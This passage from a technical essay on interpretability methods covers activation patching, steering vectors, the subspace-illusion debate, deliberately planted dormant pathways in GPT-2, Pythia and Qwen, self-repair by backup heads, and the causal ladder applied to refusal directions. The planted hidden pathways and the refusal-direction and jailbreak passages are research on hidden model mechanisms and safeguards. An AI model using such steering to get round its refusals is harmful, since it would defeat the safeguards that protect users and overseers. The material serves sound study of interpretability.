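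| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering changes the answer to class A on both inputs, but through different units. In the fifth row, the whole effect comes through u₃, which is 0 on every natural input. In the last row, the same vector works through u₁, which class A inputs normally use. A researcher who looks only at the answers would count two successes and miss that the vector acted through a dormant pathway on one prompt and an ordinary one on the other.

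The example also shows a risk of mean ablation. The average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are 0, so the network would classify it as B.

A hidden pathway can also affect the output in some contexts but not others. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, whose score adds u₃ to a number from elsewhere in the prompt. When that number is below 0.75, the network still classifies the first steered input as A. Between 0.75 and 1, it classifies the input as C, although it would not classify any natural input as C at those values. A researcher who tested only prompts with a number below 0.75 would have judged the intervention safe.

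One remedy is to keep altered activations near natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training for the distance between each patched activation and the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small penalties reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a small artificial task, an alignment trained with a version of the penalty alone transferred better to classes it had not been trained on. They warn that smaller divergence doesn't rule out active hidden pathways. The penalty doesn't distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence, and they leave a general method for doing so to future work.

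### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the best-known way a patch can activate a dormant pathway. Let an activation have two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and let the output be y = h₂. The base activation is (0, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0).

| Patch | Resulting activation | y |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ only | (0, 0) | 0 |
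| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

In the last row, the source's component along the direction is 1/√2 and the base's is 0. The patch therefore adds (0.5, 0.5), which is 1/√2 times the direction.

The coordinate h₁ is causally disconnected, since it differs between the two prompts but nothing depends on it. The coordinate h₂ is dormant, since the output depends on it but it is 0 on both prompts. Patching either coordinate alone therefore has no effect, but patching along a direction that combines them adds half the difference in h₁ to h₂, which changes the output.

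The intervention on the vector violates none of M1 to M4. If c is the component along (1, 1)/√2 and d is the component along (1, −1)/√2, then y = (c − d)/√2. In the source run, c and d are both 0.71, so they cancel. The patch raises c to 0.71 and holds d at 0, a combination that no prompt produces. So c is a cause of y by Woodward's definition, but its effect never appears in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues mention this reading, but find it implausible that so many components of real networks contain pairs of subspaces that happen to cancel exactly.

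Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small. To choose between "Mary" and "John", the model has to represent which name came first in the sentence. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information into the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use it. Wang and colleagues had found no important role for the MLP in layer 8, which lies between these two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after it, then tested both on new names, objects and sentence templates.

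Much of an MLP's activation space is disconnected from the MLP's output. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions are in the null space of its output weights. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong name. A value above 100% means that, on average, the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

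| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching a single direction in the MLP has a large effect, although replacing the entire activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the direction's effect depends on a part of it that nothing downstream can read. In the residual stream, the effect persists both when the entire activation is replaced and when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. The disconnected part there is the part that three important later heads do not read, so it can still have a small effect through other heads. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion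 because everything that earlier layers send to that token position passes through it.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction in its activations that changed the model's answer, with an even stronger effect. They did the same kind of search in the larger GPT-2 XL on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The directions they found changed the answer, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. This may explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights, works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, as other researchers had found. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to changing the activation along one direction, and that this change does almost nothing once they remove its disconnected part.

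### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" and make four objections in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

Wu and colleagues mainly object that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. Makelov and colleagues had used a small network with three hidden units that hold (x, 0, x) for input x, and output y = 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The unit h₃ carries the signal, so patching along (0, 0, 1) should count as genuine. Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along the full direction gives an output of 5, but patching along the remaining part gives only 1.8, so the test would classify h₃ as an illusion.

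That result depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is 0.45. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and at that length the patch gives 5 again, the full effect. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vector and say that this strengthens the objection, but in this network rescaling removes the objection. However, the illusory direction here, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes the rescaled test, because its connected part points the same way, along (0, 2, 1). The network has one output, which depends on the hidden layer only along a single line, so the test cannot separate the two directions. The output of GPT-2's MLP has 768 dimensions, and there the test can give different results for different directions.

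Wu and colleagues also argue that variation in the null space is a normal result of geometry. Inputs make activations vary along certain directions, and there is no reason for those directions to avoid the ones that later layers ignore. Both sides accept that in the small network the label "illusory" depends partly on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer makes the direction with that label take over the role of h₃.

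Wu and colleagues object that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they call a failure to find any structure. They note that the logit difference can halve while the answer stays the same, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. However, GPT-2's average logit difference on these sentences is about 3.5, so losing nearly half of it is a much bigger change than in that example. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components in a circuit usually contribute to the answer, and that three with effects of this size would change it.

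Their last objection is persuasive. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training on one pair can yield a direction that simply produces the source's answer, which reveals nothing about how the model stores facts.

In their DAS experiments, Wu and colleagues found that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the name-position information (about 70% interchange accuracy) and that the MLP carries hardly any. They therefore agree with Makelov and colleagues about where the model keeps this information, but disagree about what to call a direction that controls the output without being part of the normal computation. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported example as evidence of latent causal structure. An interventionist can accept that description and still deny that the direction explains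 how GPT-2 chooses a name.

### Planting a dormant pathway on purpose

Neither side could check its position directly, because nobody knows which successful interventions in a real network rely on dormant pathways. Liu and Chen, in a preprint from September 2026, created cases where the answer is known by adding dormant pathways to pretrained versions of GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit fires only if the input to a later MLP at the final token goes further in a certain direction than it does on any benchmark prompt. The units therefore never fire on the benchmark prompts and leave the model's answers to them unchanged.

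The tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet" and "he" or "she" after one like "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including full patches, differences of means at various strengths and several kinds of DAS. After each intervention, they switched off the planted pathways and checked the answer again. They labelled a successful intervention a wrong-mechanism success if the answer then flipped back.

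The planted pathways came in four families. One used new units, one pushed a single existing neuron, and one spread the same push over 64 neurons. The fourth and hardest, called in-range, spread it over 128 neurons and kept each one within the values it takes on ordinary benchmark prompts, so only the combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen then tested whether various measurements could distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 means chance performance.

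| Measurement | Pathways visible in single neurons | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations at the patched site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later layers to nearby natural activations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first row covers two distance measures from earlier work, one based on the nearest natural activation and one on the local shape of the natural activations. On the gender task, both scored below chance for every model, at 0.21 to 0.46. The interventions that worked through planted pathways were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal pathway often takes a larger one. Two other site measures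 did better in some settings, but not consistently.

This result undermines the idea that a researcher can validate a patch by showing that the patched activation looks normal. It also fits the examples above, since divergence in the null space can be very large and still be harmless.

The second row is Liu and Chen's own test, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution. After an intervention that makes the model answer "she", they force each neuron in the later MLPs back into the range it has on ordinary prompts where the model answers "she". They do this layer by layer, then measure how much of the preference for "she" disappears. The test needs no labels, only the model and a set of ordinary prompts.

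The high scores for pathways visible in single neurons are weak evidence that clamping detects them, because when a pathway is made of new units, clamping a unit to its natural range means setting it to 0, which is nearly the same operation that produced the labels. Liu and Chen acknowledge this and treat those cases as a sanity check. On in-range pathways, simple clamping scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving each layer's activations close to natural ones before clamping raised the score to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen, but on the gender task it stayed at 0.48 in Qwen and reached only 0.57 in GPT-2. No method Liu and Chen tried detects in-range pathways reliably.

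DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task in models with pathways visible in single neurons, more than half of the effect came from the pathway in 81% to 100% of its successes. On the verb task, the share was 7% or less in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. When they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, it still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases on the gender task, mostly through planted pathways. High interchange accuracy in these experiments was no evidence about the model's normal mechanism.

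Adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model in which it was tested. On the gender task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on single-neuron pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases. But when DAS was also barred from using the genuine directions, 92% to 100% of its remaining successes relied on the planted pathways despite the penalty.

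### How common are dormant pathways in unmodified models?

The planted pathways are artificial, so Liu and Chen also ran their clamping test on the original models. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the model's typical preference for one answer over the other. For full patches, differences of means and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task were suspicious.

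A harder test barred DAS from the main directions. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, when it could use neither the largest direction of variation nor the direction that ordinary DAS had found. None of these 2,232 successes was suspicious. This gives Wu and colleagues some support, because it suggests that the genuine signal extends over more directions than the researchers removed, so success in the remaining directions need not come from a dormant pathway.

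Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes were suspicious with one direction barred and 47 of 155 with four barred, or about 30% in each case. On the gender task the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of them came from patches at the final token in layer 20, and involved normally active neurons that the intervention had pushed outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these candidates because, without a planted pathway, they cannot confirm what the model would otherwise have done. Clamping can also make dependence look larger than it is when later layers compensate.

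The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring. Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to models with planted pathways. It detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its usual range. So GPT-2 and the Pythia models rarely, if ever, rely on single neurons outside their usual range after these interventions, but they could rely on unusual combinations of ordinary values that the test would miss. The test also covers only MLPs at the final token, so it misses routes through attention, and in the two largest models it covers only every second layer.

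Some of the individual numbers are unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the count of wrong-mechanism successes dropped from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and several scores changed by up to 0.21. Averages over many configurations are more trustworthy, and the main patterns held across the three random seeds used for the larger models.

### What an unnatural patch can still show

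A claim about the vector on that prompt still holds even if the network would never produce the value. It also holds if the effect runs through a dormant pathway, because that pathway starts at the site and is consistent with M2.

A claim about control can also hold when the network never produces the activation by itself, within the range of prompts on which someone has tested it. A steering vector's effect may change with context, as in Grant and colleagues' three-class example, so an engineer who relies on one needs varied test prompts more than a natural-looking activation.

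Claims about how the network normally works need more evidence than an unnatural patch provides. In the slides for their conference talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a computational pathway that does X" from finding "the" pathway that does X. An unnatural patch can support the first claim. For the second, the researcher has to show that the effect remains when the later layers stay within their ordinary behaviour, and that patching the whole component has an effect at least roughly as large as patching the subspace. The MLP direction in GPT-2 failed the second check, and the residual-stream direction passed it.

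Activations the network never produces can also undermine claims that a component is necessary. Zero-ablating the head that outputs 4 or 6 would ruin the output even on a task unrelated to singular and plural, because later layers depend on the constant 5. The researcher could conclude that the network needs the head to output something near 5. To show that the network needs the head to represent grammatical number, the researcher would have to replace the head's output with its value on a prompt that differs in number.

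Estimates of effect size need the most care. A patch within the natural range shows the effect of a change that prompts actually produce. A patch 20 times as large may have a much larger effect or none, and dividing that effect by 20 gives the effect of the smaller patch only if the effect is linear in patch size over the whole distance.

All of these judgements depend on which inputs count as ordinary. Liu and Chen estimated the natural ranges from the same templated sentences they intervened on, which use 47 pairs of nouns in one task and 20 in the other. A neuron that never fires on those sentences may fire often on computer code or German text. An activation outside the benchmark's range can therefore be normal for the model, and a pathway that looks dormant may just be one that the benchmark doesn't activate. For this reason, a claim that a network "never" produces an activation should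 specify which inputs were checked. Makelov and colleagues partly addressed this problem by checking how their residual-stream direction behaves on general web text.

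## Modularity, backup components and null results

A patch can mislead by changing the output through a route the network does not normally use, or by leaving the output unchanged. When a researcher ablates a component that helps produce an answer, the answer sometimes barely changes because later components compensate. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. It looks like a violation of modularity, the assumption that an intervention can replace one equation of a causal model without changing the others.

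### The dispute over modularity

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended modularity in a 1999 paper. They call a set of equations modular if, for each variable, an intervention can set it to some range of values while changing only that variable's own equation. Clamping a barometer needle, for example, leaves the equation for storms unchanged. Hausman and Woodward argue that each equation in a correct causal model describes a separate mechanism, and that it must be possible to disrupt each mechanism without disrupting the others.

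Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, objects that many real systems are not modular. One of her examples is a carburettor, the part of an older car engine that mixes fuel with air. Several equations describe how fuel enters and leaves its chamber, and the chamber's shape affects the coefficients in more than one of them. A mechanic who reshapes the chamber to change one relation therefore changes others too. Cartwright concludes that a model can describe a system's causes correctly without being modular.

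One reply is that reshaping the chamber is not an intervention on the amount of fuel in it. The definition concerns what happens when somebody sets that amount, for instance by draining fuel through a tube, which leaves the chamber's shape and the other equations unchanged. Hausman and Woodward can also say that if no intervention can separate two relations, the relations belong to one mechanism, and a correct model would not give them two equations. But this risks making modularity true by definition. The first reply avoids that problem, though it assumes that every variable can be set without changing the other equations, and for many real systems nobody knows whether that is true.

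### Why the full network is modular

Code can overwrite any activation in a neural network directly, so every variable can be intervened on. McGrath and colleagues treat the activations as the variables of a causal model and the network's operations as its equations. A patch replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged, even when the values they compute change. The equations give an output for any vector, so this holds even for patches far outside the natural range. For raw activations, modularity follows from how the software works, so no patching result could count against it.

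Editing weights is more like reshaping a carburettor, because one edit can change several causal relationships at once. An attention head uses the same weights at every token position, so editing them to change its output at one position also changes the equations for its output at all the others. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, so editing that matrix changes both steps. Patching avoids this problem because it changes activations and leaves the weights alone.

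### How a simplified circuit can lack it

Researchers rarely report the full network. They report a circuit with a few components and arrows, and this simplified model may not be modular. Take a network with an input x, which is 0 or 1, and three equations:

- a = x
- b = x(1 − a)
- y = a + b

| Run | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1, with a set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

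Removing a leaves y at 1 because b takes over. The equation for b is the same in all three rows, and b's value changes in the last row only because a's value changes.

Suppose a researcher has seen only the first two rows. Since b is 0 in both, the natural diagram is x → a → y, with b doing nothing. This diagram predicts that removing a will lower y to 0. To fit the third row without adding an arrow, the researcher has to say that b obeys the equation b = 0 in ordinary runs and b = x after the ablation. An intervention on a would then have changed the equation for b, which modularity rules out.

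The diagram needs an arrow from a to b. With that arrow, a single equation for b covers all three rows. Substituting a = x into that equation makes b depend on x alone and gives b = x(1 − x), which is correct in every ordinary run but wrongly predicts b = 0 after the ablation.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known example in a real model comes from GPT-2 small, on sentences where it has to choose "Mary" over "John". Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

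Wang and colleagues then searched again for heads with a direct effect on the output, this time with the name movers ablated, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these heads resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. They suspected that self-repair resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

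McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the score of the model's preferred token, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

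At middle layers, this compensation and weaker suppression by later MLPs restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablating a layer that directly contributes 2 logits would then lower the score by only about 0.6. The result shows that self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout may have encouraged it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that can work without them.

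Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on general text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

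"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in many late heads across several families of models, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later components added back more than the head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the paper found no clear relation between the direct effect and the loss from ablation. An average such as "70% restored" is therefore a poor guide to any particular prompt.

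### Where the compensation comes from

Some self-repair does not involve later heads or MLPs. Before the network computes its logits, layer normalization divides the final vector by a scale S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the other components usually shortens the vector, so the network divides what remains by a smaller number, S′, and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda derive

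change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 1, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 1.02 = −0.82, so a 2% change in scale repairs 18% of the loss. They estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because self-repair is hard to express as a fraction and they had to limit the values to between 0 and 100%.

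The choice of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalization scale shrank on about 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating a head in the last layer, where only normalization could respond, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

Some self-repair also comes from later MLPs, which suppress a token less when the head that supports it is ablated. A few neurons account for much of this. Rushing and Nanda found that in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, a single neuron often restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. But these neurons change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

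The backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to act as backups because of what they read. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers read, they began to copy names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue and that the name movers normally remove it. But the swap also discards everything else that the layers in between had written, so it does not isolate the name movers' part. Rushing and Nanda speculate that many heads work this way, each doing whatever earlier heads have left undone. They also mention evidence against this as a general account, such as that induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

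In some models, adjacent layers partly counteract each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's. The average cosine between the two was about −0.2, where −1 would be exact opposition. The pattern was absent early in training and developed later.

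To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, they scaled the first layer's contribution to between zero and two times its normal size before the second layer read it. The second layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the cosine became positive in the earlier layers, so the second layer wrote partly in the direction of the missing vector. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in unnatural states, and that this compensation may have a separate cause. The pattern is also absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup name movers there.

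### Which part has failed?

The name movers, backup heads and suppressing neurons apply the same functions before and after an ablation, so the ablation does not violate modularity in the network. A diagram fails when it omits an arrow that the ablation makes important, such as one from the name movers to the backup heads, or when it treats a suppressing neuron's output as a constant.

With layer normalization, the arrows in the causal graph may all be right, but the equation for the output is wrong. It treats the logit as a plain sum of the components' contributions, which is accurate only while the scale S stays fixed. A researcher can make the sum correct by freezing S during the ablation, but the result no longer measures the ablation's effect in the real network, which would have rescaled the vector.

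In other cases, a null result involves no failure of modularity. Suppose two heads write the same name and the output needs only one of them. A causal diagram with the right arrows and equations predicts that removing either head alone will not change the output. This is surprising if one expects every cause to make a difference by itself.

Modularity would truly fail only if an intervention changed another component's function. For example, if a researcher removed a head and then trained the network further, the other components' weights would change, much as a brain reorganizes after a lesion. The patching experiments described here involve no retraining, so the weights stay fixed.

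Adding every missing arrow is not practical, because any later component can read what a head writes to the residual stream, and a diagram with all the arrows would be the full network again. A useful diagram has to omit most of them, so it will be reliable for some interventions and not for others. For example, the toy diagram without the arrow from a to b still correctly predicts what happens when someone sets b. A few extra arrows may often be enough, since in the examples above only one later attention layer responded to an ablation.

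### What a null result shows

A null result shows only that one change to a component's value made no difference on one prompt, so the component may still have a causal role. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* warns that interventions on one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. It distinguishes two kinds with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. In overdetermination, the rocks hit together and either would have been enough to break the bottle. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise.

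Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption and says that simple ablation would find the active cause but miss the backup. Ablation finds the active cause only if the backup compensates incompletely. In the toy network, removing a has no effect on y, so ablation misses both a and its backup.

Four small networks show how much a null result leaves undetermined. In each, the clean input is x = 1, the corrupted input is x = 0, and y equals x without intervention. Noising copies a corrupted value into the clean run, and denoising copies a clean value into the corrupted run. The table gives the size of the change in y.

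| Network | Noise a | Denoise a | Noise a, hold b at its clean value | Noise a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused: a = x, b = x, y = x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancelling: a = x, b = a, y = x + a − b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup: a = x, b = x(1 − a), y = a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicate: a = x, b = x, y = the smaller of 1 and a + b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising a gives a null result in all four networks, although a is idle in only one of them. The other experiments distinguish the networks. Denoising a reveals the backup and duplicate cases, and holding b fixed, as in path patching, reveals cancellation.

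Component b in the backup network is 0 on both inputs, so patching b alone changes nothing in either direction, and a sweep over single components will miss it. To find it, a researcher has to disable a first and then intervene on b, which is how Wang and colleagues found their backup heads.

Perfect redundancy may be uncommon in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. When several components push the output the same way, their effects usually add, so removing one measurably changes the output. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about backup heads. If the backups restore 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. Researchers are more likely to miss components whose effects are near the threshold for including them in a circuit. Mueller adds that some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant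 than others, in which case the missed components would not be a random sample.

### Noising, denoising and interaction

Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components as OR gates, where either component is enough to produce the behavior. Patching one component at a time therefore finds them when denoising but misses them when noising. The results reverse for an AND gate, which needs both components.

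In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) give a general account of the gap between the two methods. Suppose M is the component and R is the information that reaches later layers without passing through M. The output is y(M, R), where M and R are each 1 if clean and 0 if corrupted.

- Noising effect = y(1, 1) − y(0, 1)
- Denoising effect = y(1, 0) − y(0, 0)
- Interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

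For an AND gate, the noising effect is 1 and the denoising effect is 0, so the interaction is +1. The interaction is −1 for an OR gate and for *a* in the toy backup network.

The interaction can be large in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of the "Mary and John" sentences, in which the corrupted prompt has three different names. For one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, the noising effect averaged 0.294 logits and the denoising effect 2.575, so the interaction was −2.281. This head ranked twelfth in the model by noising effect and first by denoising effect.

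Denoising misses other heads. Nine heads in the circuit help detect that a name is repeated. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26 heads, but denoising ranked only one that high. Their signal matters only when the rest of the run also reflects the repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

Two variables can interact without any equation changing. In a network with y = MR, the effect of M depends on R, but the equation stays the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention a study in which alcohol seemed to cause a stomach infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. If so, a single answer to "what does alcohol do?" would be misleading, but the interaction would not be a flaw in the causal model. Interventionists already define an effect relative to background circumstances, and noising and denoising measure the effect of M against different backgrounds.

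The size of the interaction depends on how far the corrupted prompt moves both M and R, and on how sharply the later computation curves. Suppose y = (M + R)². If M and R are both 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt, the noising effect is 4 − 1 = 3, the denoising effect is 1 − 0 = 1, and the interaction is 2. If the corrupted values are 0.9 instead, the two effects are 0.39 and 0.37, and the interaction is 0.02. Making both changes ten times smaller makes the interaction a hundred times smaller. If the later computation is linear, the interaction is always 0.

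This explains why the two methods agree when the prompts are closely matched. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between their rankings of the heads was 0.996 for choosing a singular or plural verb, where the prompts differ in one word. For the "Mary and John" task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompts swapped the two names, but 0.509 when they used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15.

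However, agreement between the methods does not always mean the experiment is better. With swapped names, noising left all four heads in the circuit's "induction" group out of the top 26, though one of them ranked second with three names. Both swapped prompts contain a repeated name, so the activity of a component that only detects the repetition differs less between them. Closely matched prompts reduce the interaction partly because patching misses components that depend on it.

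### Intervening on several components at once

Noising and denoising single components can't show how components affect one another, so researchers also need joint interventions. To test whether the backup heads in GPT-2 small replace the name movers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared each head's noising effect with the name movers intact and with them ablated.

| Head (layer.head) | Label from Wang and colleagues | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
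|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

When the name movers are removed, head 10.2 behaves roughly as a backup should, and head 11.2, which normally hurts the answer, starts to help. The largest change is in head 10.7, which is not a backup head. It normally lowers the logit of the correct name and stops doing so after the removal, like the suppressing neurons that Rushing and Nanda found.

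The effects of three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers differed by at most 0.02 logits between the two conditions, so on this measure they are not backups for the name movers. This does not strictly contradict Wang and colleagues, who used a different ablation and chose the heads by their direct effects after the name movers were removed. But the label "backup" covers heads with different roles.

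Wang and colleagues use joint interventions to test whether a circuit is complete. They remove the same set of heads from the circuit and the full model, then compare the two logit differences. If the model has a parallel route that the circuit omits, removing the included route will ruin the circuit's performance but not the model's. The test checks whether the circuit still predicts the model's behaviour when someone intervenes on its parts, which is what modularity requires of a simplified model.

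The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the mismatch found sets where it reached up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference. The heads in those sets usually came from several classes and had no obvious common function. Checking every case is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

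Ablating more heads can reduce performance less. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The contribution of the 118 heads outside the circuit therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when it is, and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated.

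## What causal claims the experiments support

One experiment can establish the causal claim that ablating these 26 heads lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by 4.75, but it does not settle the much stronger claim that these heads are how GPT-2 small predicts the name.

Refusal shows how such claims can build on one another. Chat models decline some requests, such as those for help with a burglary. Researchers can take a model's mean activation at one layer over requests it refuses, subtract the mean over requests it answers, and scale the result to length 1 to get a refusal direction, r. For an activation h, the number c = r · h measures how far h extends along r. Researchers can steer with r or patch c alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues as evidence that steering vectors can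 induce refusal.

### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's causal ladder to classify claims about refusal. The ladder has three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be read off this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
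| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt that got past the model's refusals, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have produced a refusal on that run | Whether the change works on other prompts |

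A correlation between the activations and the refusal is weak evidence that the activations cause the refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else, such as the topic of weapons, that affects both.

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. They gave each claim one rung for its method and another for its wording. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed, for example when researchers reported a patching result with the word "encodes" or as "the circuit". That share depends on how one assigns verbs to rungs. Joshi and colleagues grant that some of these words may just be conventions of the field, and they do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

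A patch counts as an intervention on the ladder whether researchers describe it as changing a vector or a concept. Conditions M1 to M4 distinguish the two descriptions and so give a finer ordering.

| Claim | Applied to refusal | What it needs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| This change altered this output on these prompts | Adding r made the model refuse | M1 to M4 for the activation, with the softer M1 for steering | Run each prompt with and without the change |
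| The component mediates the behaviour | A harmful request leads to refusal by way of c | M1 to M4 for c, with values that real prompts produce | Copy c between matched harmful and harmless requests, in both directions |
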